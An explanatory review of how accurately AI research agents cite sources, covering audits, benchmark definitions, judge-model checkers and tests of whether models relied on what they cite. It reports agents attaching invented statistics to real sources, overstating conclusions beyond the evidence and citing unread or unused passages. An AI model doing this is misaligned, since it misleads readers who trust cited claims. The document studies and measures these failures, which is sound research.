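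Citations supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a source in AI-Q's final reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The main agent caused 84.7% of the traced errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, however, it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher agent.

The method may overstate the main agent's share, because it stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and attaches a citation, and the main agent copies the figure but drops the citation, the method attributes the error only to the main agent, even though both were at fault.

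The type of error matters more to a reader than where it began. In AI-Q, only about 31% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. In the rest, the main agent or the researcher had the information but cited it badly or not at all. If the traced errors are typical, about 13% of the sentences that needed a source contained a hallucination (31% of the 41.3% that failed). That is much better than a citation recall of 58.7% suggests, though the method can miss errors in the web pages.

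MS-Agent scored low partly for a technical reason. Its reports sometimes cite the system's internal notes by number, which readers can't interpret, so Hirsch and colleagues ignored those citations. TrajectoryKit has a more serious problem, since about 95% of its errors were hallucinations and its main agent repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. An automatic rating of report quality still put it close to MS-Agent.

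The traces also show how laundering can happen inside one system. In an AI-Q report on the US Space Force, the search tool's summary included a commitment to share tracking data, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned that commitment. The researcher agent repeated it and added links to the pages. The main agent then put it in the final report, citing real articles that didn't mention the commitment. In another case, the researcher agent invented commands for a Google cloud service and cited Google's documentation. The main agent reduced them to a vague recommendation with the same citation, which made the error harder to notice.

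### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues used these results to improve AI-Q. In one version, they gave the main agent excerpts from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. In another, they added the instruction "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the main agent's prompt. They tested each change separately on 50 questions.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
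|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Excerpts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Extra instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes need few resources, and neither seems to make the reports worse. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four percentage points, so a gain of five points could be due to chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might settle this, but the paper doesn't report one.

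The extra instruction cut uncited outputs from 48% to 13% of the main agent's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The agent may often have replaced a missing citation with an incomplete one. Using excerpts seems more promising because it removes the step with the highest error rate, and it produced the larger gain in precision.

### Why other benchmarks give different scores

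Other benchmarks give much higher or lower scores for similar systems. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent, 81% for Google's Gemini, 84% for Grok and 90% for Perplexity. Two older Claude models with ordinary web search reached 94%. Onweller and colleagues took questions from the same benchmark, as did Hirsch and colleagues, so the questions alone can't explain their much lower scores.

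The definitions differ. In *DeepResearch Bench*, a judge model extracts statements together with the page each one cites, and the score is the share of these statements that the page supports. This is a form of citation precision, and uncited statements don't affect it. How much this matters is easiest to see with an invented report on velorast that has ten sentences in need of a source:

- Six sentences have their own citation, and the cited page supports five of them.
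- Three come just before a cited sentence in the same passage, and its source doesn't support them.
- One has no citation anywhere near it.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 5 of the 6 sentences with their own citation | 83% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 5 of the 9 sentences that the software pairs with a source | 56% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 5 of the 10 sentences that need a source | 50% |

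All three scores apply to the same report, but the first is a form of citation precision, so it is the one comparable to the 17% of quotations that are wrong in medical papers written by people. In spring 2025, 10% to 22% of the agents' statements were unsupported, which is in the same range as the human rate. The comparison is rough because a judge model checked the agents' statements, while people checked the medical papers.

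The agents differ more in errors per report than in accuracy rate. Gemini's reports had about 111 supported statements each and Perplexity's about 31. At their accuracy rates, that means roughly 25 unsupported statements per report for Gemini and 3 for Perplexity.

The lowest scores in *DeepResearch Bench* may reflect missing citations more than wrong ones. One version of Perplexity's ordinary search model scored 39%, but the benchmark counts a report with no cited statements as 0% and doesn't show how many such reports there were. In a clearer example from *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored 5% and 1% on "citation integrity", mainly because they rarely connected a claim to a particular source.

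The 65% figure comes from *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and measures how well reports met experts' criteria for citations, not how often their citations were accurate. For each of 100 tasks, experts wrote a list of criteria, including about five on citations to primary sources such as company filings. A judge model decided which criteria each report met, and more important criteria earned more points. Perplexity's agent earned 65% of the points for citations, and the other systems earned 42% to 56%. A report could support every sentence with an accurate citation to a news article and still score badly.

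Even the 65% depends on the calculation, and rises to 75% if every criterion counts equally. The same agent's overall score was 70.5% with one judge model and 50.4% with another, although it came first with both. Perplexity employees designed the benchmark from questions by Perplexity users, so the agent's first place is weak evidence that it is better than its competitors. *DRBench Pro* (2026) warns that comparisons between benchmarks must allow for different settings, model versions and definitions.

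### Newer models and overstated conclusions

The most recent large audit, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), covers newer models but measures a different problem. It defines "smoothing" as drawing a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited evidence as a whole. For example, a report might say that velorast works for insomnia and cite a trial that found this, while another trial in its reference list found no effect in older patients. The citation would pass an ordinary support check, but the conclusion would still be misleading.

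Their method takes the main conclusions from a report and searches all the documents it cites, once for supporting evidence and once for evidence that limits or contradicts the claim. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, the share of such conclusions was:

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
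|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These rates are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the percentages. Invented conclusions were rare, and no system in this table received the worst score for more than 2% of its conclusions.

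In the audit, systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, with Gemini at the extreme. But within any one system, reports with more documents were hardly worse than reports with fewer (a correlation of 0.03). We would expect this pattern if the differences came from how each system works, which is further reason to doubt that extra sources cause most of the errors.

Many agents seem not to read what they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%). For the rest, it relied mostly on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. Sonnet 5 opened 34 of the 1,458 it cited (2%), but this counts only pages it fetched explicitly, so it may have seen more text in its search results.

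To test whether reading would help, Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, turned off web search and asked for a new report. They also tried adding instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence.

| What the model received | Luna, scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5, scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
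| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Neither change alone helped Luna much, but together they removed more than half of the misleading conclusions from both models' reports. An instruction to be careful is of limited use if the model wasn't given the sentence that restricts a finding, and a model that was given it may still leave it out unless asked to include it. The new reports were more accurate but also 1.3 to 1.4 times as long.

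The audit didn't include reports by people, but Singha Roy and colleagues mention an earlier study by Peters and Chin-Yee, in which model-written summaries of scientific texts were nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralize. That study tested older models on summaries of single texts, so it doesn't show how current agents compare with people who write reviews.

No recent audit seems to have repeated the plain support check on long reports by these newer models. Two smaller tests come close. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) required models to back clinical claims with exact quotations. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98% of its claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of its claims, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 for 60%. A genuine quotation shows that the words exist in the source, but not that they support the claim.

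In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), two human reviewers compared literature reviews that three AI tools wrote from 102 articles. Google's NotebookLM altered seven quotations. Claude cited 79 articles and covered all 18 that the researchers considered substantial, while OpenAI's Codex covered 13 of them with only 27 citations. The reviewers disagreed about which review was better. The one who ranked Claude's first still noted that its length gave it "more opportunities to get it wrong".

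## Checking whether a source supports a claim

Most error rates for deep research agents rely on judge models, which make mistakes too. Rejecting good citations raises an agent's measured error rate, and accepting bad ones lowers it. The same models could also check citations in human-written or machine-written text before anyone reads it. Their usefulness would depend on how many wrong citations they catch and how often they flag correct ones.

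### Five steps

Suppose a report says, "Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep by nine minutes, and a third of patients had headaches." It cites the trial by Hartmann and Oyelaran after the first half of the sentence and a registry of side effects after the second. To check the trial citation, a person or program has to:

1. isolate the claim that belongs to the trial, which is the nine minutes and not the headaches
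2. obtain the trial's full text
3. find the passages about the time to fall asleep
4. decide whether they support the claim, support part of it, contradict it, or leave it open
5. record the verdict with the passage and a reason, so that someone else can confirm it quickly

*RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) measured how well a tool for peer reviewers handles most of these steps. In eight manuscripts, the tool linked the right claim to the citation 86% of the time. It found the full text for 57.6% of a separate set of 992 references. That rate was 86% in computer science and physics but 35% in biomedicine, and more than half of the missing texts had no free copy. In 68% of searches of full biomedical papers, the tool found a passage that human annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 98% when it searched only an abstract. If the 35% and 68% rates both hold, the tool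 would find the right passage for only about a quarter of biomedical references.

In the fourth step, a single passage can show that a source supports or contradicts a claim, but a checker has to look through the whole text before concluding that the source doesn't address it. For some paywalled papers, RefVerifier retrieved only the free first pages and returned "Not Supported" instead of reporting that it couldn't open the source.

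### People, classifiers and judge models

Traditionally, people compare the claim with the source, ideally two of them working independently. This is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about $15 an hour for 15 checks, and those were checks of web pages, not medical papers. A chatbot can speed up the search while a person makes the decision. *Enhancing quotation accuracy assessment with Chatpdf* assessed 398 medical quotations with a program that answers questions about a PDF, and found errors in 22.1%. The program gave a comprehensive answer for 84.5% of the correct quotations, but this doesn't show how well it detects incorrect ones.

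People also disagree with one another. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared trained human judges with GPT-4o on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. The two chose the same grade (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases, and the human judges chose "no support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o. Another person then reassessed 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the first human judge (0.07). Both figures are low, so neither GPT-4o nor the human judges are a reliable standard. On other topics, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. They may have followed the model, so a person who reviews a machine's verdict isn't an independent check.

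Entailment classifiers are models trained to classify whether one text follows from another. They are usually much smaller than chatbots, so they need less computing power, but they normally output a label without an explanation. Judge models are general language models that receive the claim, the source and written instructions, and can output an explanation with the verdict.

Studies usually compare these methods by F1, calculated separately for each label, such as "supported". Let *TP* be the number of citations that correctly received the label, *FP* the number that wrongly received it, and *FN* the number that should have received it but did not. Then

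F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, and if every citation gets exactly one label, it equals the share labelled correctly. The difference matters when errors are rare. Suppose 17 of 100 citations are wrong and a checker accepts all 100. Its micro-F1 is 83%. Its F1 is 91% for correct citations and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 45%.

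Li and colleagues combined seven datasets into a benchmark to compare the methods. On the three datasets they kept out of training, an entailment classifier reached a macro-F1 of 80.5% and GPT-4 reached 78.9%. Further training on the benchmark's other data raised the classifier's score to 83.4%. Of more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5, two thirds came from overlooked details. Another 27% arose because the human annotators had seen the whole web page while the model received only an excerpt.

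Newer judge models differ in how cautious they are. *DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on whether an abstract supported a claim. GPT-5.4 labeled 33% of the supported claims as unsettled by the abstract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake, accepting 34% of the claims that the abstract did not settle. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

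Combined systems also search for the evidence. DeepSciVerify reads the abstract first and fetches the full text only if the abstract doesn't settle the claim, which happened in a third of cases. It labelled 86.7% of its test citations correctly, 4.5 percentage points more than the best model given only abstracts. But the test set had only 91 citations, so the gain is about four citations. *sciwrite-lint* gives a model the sections of the paper closest in meaning to the claim. If the model finds no support, it has to pick out the relevant sentences and judge again, which may prevent some false alarms.

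### VeriCite: nine kinds of error and eight models

The most detailed test of recent judge models is VeriCite, the dataset that Liu and colleagues built around their nine categories of citation error. Each of its 1,453 citations pairs a citing text with a passage from the cited paper. Of these citations, 504 are correct and 949 are wrong.

Part of VeriCite comes from an earlier collection of correct and deliberately distorted citations, which two researchers sorted into the new categories. The rest comes from questions and answers about papers on language processing. Annotators turned each answer into a correct citing sentence, distorted it in one of the nine ways, and wrote down what was wrong. When they labelled a sample of each other's distortions without seeing the original label, their agreement (kappa) was 0.63.

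Eight models then labeled every citation as correct or as one of the nine errors. Seven did this twice, with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Liu and colleagues also calculated a binary score by merging the nine errors into a single label. All figures in the table are macro-F1.

| Model | Ten-way, with reasoning | Ten-way, without | Binary, with reasoning | Binary, without |
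|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 397B | 60.1% | 42.5% | 95.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 59.1% | | 93.2% | |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 58.5% | 42.2% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 38.3% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.9% | 34.3% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 49.4% | 37.3% | 96.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.3% | 49.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.3% | 34.7% | 93.4% | 89.8% |

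Reasoning added an average of 13.0 points to the ten-way score but only 1.4 points to the binary one. It helped most with over-generalized and over-specific claims. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the only model that did worse on the ten-way task with reasoning. The drop was slight, and a second run gave nearly the same result.

The binary scores can't be right if the detailed ones are. Merging the error labels doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so the F1 for correct citations should stay the same. For GPT-6.1-sol, it is 0.82. Even with a perfect F1 for the merged error label, the average of the two would be 91%, but the paper reports 93.2%. The scores for all eight models have this problem. Based on the detailed scores, the binary macro-F1 should be between 80% and 90%. Reasoning may also improve simple error detection by more than 1.4 points, since the F1 for correct citations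 rose by about seven points on average.

The ten-way scores are low partly because rare categories count as much as common ones. Partial evidence and "other" together make up 3% of the citations but a fifth of the macro-F1, and almost every model scored zero on "other". With reasoning, the models did very well on citations whose passage was unrelated to the claim (F1 of 0.92 to 0.99) and fairly well on wrong numbers (0.73 to 0.87). They did worst on over-specific claims (0.17 to 0.52) and partial evidence (0.19 to 0.43).

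A low score for a category doesn't always mean that a model accepted the error, because it may have flagged the citation under another label. Checkers are more reliable at flagging errors than at diagnosing them. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker for legal answers often agreed with two law-trained annotators that a claim lacked support but not on what was wrong. The annotators had a kappa of 0.85 with each other and only 0.28 with the checker.

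Models accepted some errors that they had detected. One citing text had "device learning" instead of "machine learning", and Qwen-3.6-Plus treated this as a minor typo. Another stated that a dataset had 300 more annotations than its predecessor. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated that the difference was 278 but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, as many human readers probably would. In contrast, GPT-6.1-sol flagged a sentence that the annotators had accepted. The sentence said that a dataset included "user questions", and the model flagged it because the passage mentioned only training data for software that classifies what users want. Five of the eight models chose an error label for it.

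VeriCite is easier than checking a real paper. People created its errors on purpose, and 45% of the errors belong to the "no evidence" category, which was easiest for the models. The models also received the right passage, so the test skips the second and third steps and most of the first.

### Errors that nobody planted

*Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) collected errors that authors had made themselves. Life sciences students examined 3,063 citations of 100 highly cited articles, marked the relevant passages, and found errors in 39.2% of the citations. This is more than twice the average from the medical meta-analysis, but a third of the errors are in a category the team added for citations that don't make clear what they refer to. Without that category, the error rate is 25.6%.

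The students often disagreed about the labels, with a kappa of 0.31 after some practice, compared with an average of 0.73 in the medical studies. This is partly because the students had more error types to choose from. They later reviewed and corrected each other's work, but many of the final labels are probably still debatable, and no checker could match all of them.

The team then reduced the labels to three and tested GPT-4 and an entailment classifier called MultiVerS. Both worked with sentences that a search program had selected from the article, 20 for MultiVerS and five for GPT-4.

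| F1 score | MultiVerS | GPT-4 | MultiVerS with the students' passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Not accurate | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Irrelevant | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 had the better micro-F1 because it accepted most citations and most citations were accurate, but it found hardly any of the inaccurate ones. The last column shows how much the passage matters. Even the 20 selected sentences included only about half of those the students had marked. The jump for irrelevant citations may be misleading because the students marked no passage for them, so a model could identify them from the missing text alone.

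Newer models have not solved the problem. Mocan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-terra on 100 citations from this corpus. It matched the label in 72% to 73% of cases when given the students' passages and in 59% to 64% when given passages from the tool's own search. More reasoning made little difference. If these 100 citations have the same mix of labels as the whole corpus, a checker that accepted every citation would score about 64%. The model's scores are low partly because the corpus counts weak support and oversimplification as errors, while Mocan and colleagues counted "partially supported" as supported.

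In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu tested language models with two methods between November 2024 and January 2025. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right in 69% of cases with both methods. It found 55 of 220 errors when it received the whole cited article, and 113 when a search program first narrowed the article to five sentences. Since the accuracy was the same, it must also have wrongly flagged roughly one more correct citation for each additional error it caught.

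Tests with planted errors give a very different impression. The citation auditor in *ScientistCrew* (2026), an AI system for writing papers, caught every citation that the developers had pointed at the wrong paper and raised no false alarms on the untouched ones. *sciwrite-lint* found 98.5% of the errors that its developer had injected into papers. Such tests show that a checker works on clear mistakes, but they give little evidence of whether it would catch a slightly overstated result, which is closer to what the students found.

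In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included 222 citations from Smith and Cumberledge's study of general science journals. Adding the sentences from the cited paper that were most similar to its abstract worked better than adding those most similar to the citing sentence. This result is plausible because a sentence that resembles the claim may omit the same condition that the claim omits, but the result needs a larger test with natural errors.

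### False alarms and base rates

As with existence checks, even a low false-alarm rate matters when most citations are correct. Suppose a hypothetical checker catches 80% of wrong citations and flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 citations at an error rate of 17%, as in the medical literature, and at 8%, about the rate of major errors.

| | 170 errors | 80 errors |
|---|---|---|
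| Errors caught | 136 | 64 |
| Errors missed | 34 | 16 |
| False alarms | 83 | 92 |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 41% |
| Share of unflagged citations that are wrong | 4.4% | 1.9% |

The checker performs equally well in both columns, but most of its flags in the second are wrong. For most of them to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall below 7%. Flags are less likely to be right when a draft has fewer errors, so a checker that works well on careless drafts could be a nuisance to careful authors.

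Real judge models can be worse than this invented one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 624 citations in one report, where about 60% of the cited claims contained planted errors. The models caught at least 86% of even the subtlest kinds of error, but they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (GPT-OSS-120B) of the supported citations. At 18%, the first column of the table would have about 150 false alarms instead of 83. The exact rates are uncertain because only about 115 of the citations were supported, all in the same report.

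RefVerifier was also too strict. In the eight manuscripts, it marked 25 of 118 supported claims (21%) as only partly supported. Reviewers who tried it said that small differences in terminology often caused this.

These results affect audits of deep research agents. Leung and colleagues used Onweller and colleagues' scoring method, so the low fact-check scores in that audit may partly reflect a strict judge. If 80% of an agent's citations are good and the judge accepts 70% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, only 57% will pass. Other judges are too lenient, including the one in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which agreed with the researchers on 69% of claims, and on 75% after the team excluded one system whose claims were hard to interpret. Auditors therefore have to measure how often their own judge is wrong.

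The same problem affects attempts to measure human error rates with a model. Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu ran their better method on 2,898 citations and it flagged 34%, which they see as confirming that errors are common. If *q* is the true error rate, *s* the share of errors caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share flagged = *s* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*)

The paper reports that the checker caught 51% of wrong citations, but not how often it flagged correct ones. If that false-alarm rate is 20%, the true error rate is 45%. If it is 30%, the true error rate is 19%. The paper also reports that 98 of the 100 cited articles had at least one wrong citation. With 29 citations per article, a checker with a 10% false-alarm rate would flag at least one in 95% of the articles even if every citation were correct.

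### Which uses the evidence supports

The strongest case for automated checkers is to sort citations before a person checks them. In the first column of the table, someone who reads only the 219 flagged citations finds 136 of the 170 errors. At 15 checks an hour, this takes about 15 hours, instead of 67 to check them all. The benefit may be smaller for natural errors. A checker that catches only about half of them, like the one based on Gemini, would leave 83 of the 170 in the text. Authors are well suited to using such a tool on their own drafts because they know the sources and lose only a few minutes to a false alarm.

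A retrieval-equipped model could run the same check on its own answer. When the check flags a claim, the model should search again or read more of the source. In the second column, deleting every flagged claim would remove more correct claims than wrong ones.

Writers can also make the check easier by supplying an exact quotation with each claim. Ordinary code can confirm that the quotation is in the source, and the judge has only a sentence or two to compare. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two human annotators and a judge model graded 70 claims with their quotations, and pairwise kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86. They agreed far more than graders did in the tests with longer passages. A quotation can still omit the sentence that restricts a finding, so someone other than the person or model that chose it should make the final judgment on a surprising claim.

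One judge model may be good enough for comparing two AI systems if people recheck a random sample of its verdicts for each system. The sample needs to include citations the judge accepted, so that people can find the ones it accepted wrongly.

The evidence does not support rejecting a paper or punishing an author because a model found a quotation error. It is easier to prove that a reference doesn't exist than to show that a real source fails to support a claim, and people often disagree about the latter. A tool also shouldn't label every citation that passes its check "verified". In the first column, 34 wrong citations would carry that label, which would launder the errors by giving readers less reason to open the sources.

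## Testing whether a model relied on the source it cites

A citation is unfaithful if the model took the claim from memory or from another passage, even if the cited source supports it. This matters when the memory is wrong or the source changes. If the journal corrects velorast's nine minutes to six, a model that relies on memory may still write nine while citing the corrected article. Van Dort and Heuss are most concerned about fields such as medicine, where many readers can't judge the source themselves and trust an answer more because it has a citation.

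### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to write cited answers. The model answered real user questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short cited statement from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and ran the model again. The added phrase didn't support the answer, so they took a citation of that passage as a sign that the model had reached its answer first and then cited a passage with matching words.

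| Passage with the planted words | Share of cases in which the model cited it for the statement |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These figures cover only the 63% to 70% of cases in which the new answer repeated the statement. The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but the test measured how often the model cited passages containing planted words, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from, since a model could take the answer from the right passage and then cite the wrong one. It covered only one model and one set of questions.

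Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a comparison without planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on a set based on other web pages.

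Wallat and colleagues' comparison shows that a raw citation rate can be misleading. When they planted words in a passage the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words, the rate was 100%, because they had chosen only passages the model cited. They avoided this problem by counting only citations for the planted statement.

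Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, throughout the test, a model that cites the planted passage may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted passage does contain the claim's words.

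Van Dort and Heuss tested which internal values in Llama-3.1-8B affect whether it cites a document. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other. A name that appeared in both the question and the document, such as "Uganda", had a strong effect. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore use parallel processes to answer and to determine whether to cite, but the study didn't trace how it produced the answers.

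### Three changes to the source

A more direct test changes the cited source and checks whether the claim changes too.

| Change | What happens if the model relied on the passage | Why the claim might stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the passage | The claim disappears or becomes less likely | The claim came from memory, or another passage contains it |
| Change nine minutes to seven | The answer gives seven | As above, or the model rejected the new figure |
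| Swap the passage for an irrelevant one | The claim disappears or becomes less likely | The claim came from memory, or another passage contains it |

Swapping the cited passage for an irrelevant one of similar length keeps prompt length from explaining a different answer. If the model repeats its old claim and cites the irrelevant passage for it, it isn't choosing its citations by content.

Changing a fact in the retrieved passages is often the most informative test because it can produce a new answer that is traceable to them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six open models in *Cited but Unused*. They picked a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it in all the passages and asked the question again. In one case, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that date. In another, they dated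 the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, but the model answered 1977 and cited three of the altered passages.

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. Among the five Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers edit the passages. Abbas and colleagues at first forgot to change the titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the edited date was two to five years from the truth, and for 16.3% when it was more than a century off. A model that rejects an absurd date may well have read the passage, so the smaller changes give the better estimate.

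The largest Qwen model often detected the edits. In 140 cases it gave the false date but added that the source seemed to be wrong. The researchers counted these answers as claims from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

Asking the model the same question without any passages is a poor substitute for this test, because a model that can recall a fact may still take its answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values from memory, but it followed the edited passages for 191 of them.

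Abbas and colleagues also report that entailment classifiers couldn't tell whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. They consider this unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a source that agrees with its answer. That argument holds for unedited passages, but in their test the true date was missing from every cited passage, so a checker that compared the dates would have detected the mismatch. The result probably reflects a weakness in the classifiers more than a limit of support checks in general.

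### The removal score

Removing a passage can make a claim less likely without making it disappear. Researchers can measure this if they have access to the model's probabilities:

removal score = log *p*(claim | all passages) − log *p*(claim | all passages except the cited one)

Suppose a model has written "Velorast shortened the time to fall asleep by" and gives "nine minutes" a probability of 0.60. Without the trial, the probability falls to 0.06. Using natural logarithms, the score is

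log 0.60 − log 0.06 = −0.51 + 2.81 = 2.30

which means that the trial made the claim ten times as likely. If the probability had fallen only to 0.55, the score would be 0.09, and the model would hardly have needed the trial. A negative score means that the passage made the claim less likely.

The calculation keeps the earlier part of the answer fixed, which can hide a source's influence. If the first sentence already gives nine minutes, the model can copy that figure into the fifth sentence even without access to the trial. It is therefore best to score a claim where it first appears.

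Scoring every passage requires one run with all of them and another with each passage removed in turn. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes ways to make this more than 300 times faster in some cases, such as reusing earlier calculations and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. But many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for scoring. For those models, a team can generate the answer many times with and without the passage and compare how often the claim appears.

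### Estimating influence from random removals

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sources at once. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection, with each source having a 50% chance of staying.
3. Calculate the probability *p* that the model would still write the original claim, and convert it to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
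4. Repeat this with other random selections.
5. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sources were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets the weights of most sources to zero, and the remaining weights are the scores.

Testing random selections of sources takes relatively few runs because usually only a few sources matter for a claim. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while removing the sentences one at a time would have taken 98 runs.

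The score measures how much a source sentence influenced what the model wrote, whether or not the sentence supports it. If the model misreads nine minutes as nineteen, the misread sentence should still get a high score. A support check would reject the citation, and the score would show which sentence to look at.

In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removing the sources that the method scored highest lowered the claim's probability at least as much as removing those picked by other methods. Abbas and colleagues asked the harder question of whether the method can identify claims that came from the model's memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, it ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the passages about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, though this estimate is rough because only 35 claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues suspect that removing passages works poorly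 when several of them contain the same fact.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose that the trial and the review both give nine minutes, and that the model needs only one of them:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "nine minutes" |
|---|---|
| Trial and review | 0.60 |
| Review only | 0.60 |
| Trial only | 0.60 |
| Neither | 0.06 |

Removing either the trial or the review alone changes nothing, so each has a removal score of zero, but removing both gives a score of 2.30. Someone who tested only the trial might conclude that the model had answered from memory. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) describes the same problem with repeated sentences, each of which seems worthless while the other is present.

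Removing passages at random partly solves this, because both passages are missing in about a quarter of the runs. But a linear equation has to divide the effect between them, so in this example each would get a weight of about 1.6, half of what the trial would get if it were the only source.

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such copies are in long documents such as financial reports. About 20% of the questions in the main sample relied on a fact that also appeared outside the passage marked as the source. Claude labelled the documents, and two human reviewers then found copies it had missed, so the true share may be closer to a third.

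They then covered up facts that had copies and asked four models the questions again. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest of the four, had answered 32 of these questions correctly. It still got 94% of them right when the researchers covered only the marked passage, and 53% when they covered all the known copies. Some answers stayed correct even then because the fact was still visible elsewhere, for example in a figure. Across the four models, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked passage was covered but became wrong when all the known copies were. ContextCite divided the credit much as in the velorast example, giving the marked passage about a third of its usual score.

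The obvious remedy is to remove all copies of a fact together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) does this by grouping similar passages and removing one group at a time. This shows whether the answer depends on the retrieved fact but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, not which copy the model used.

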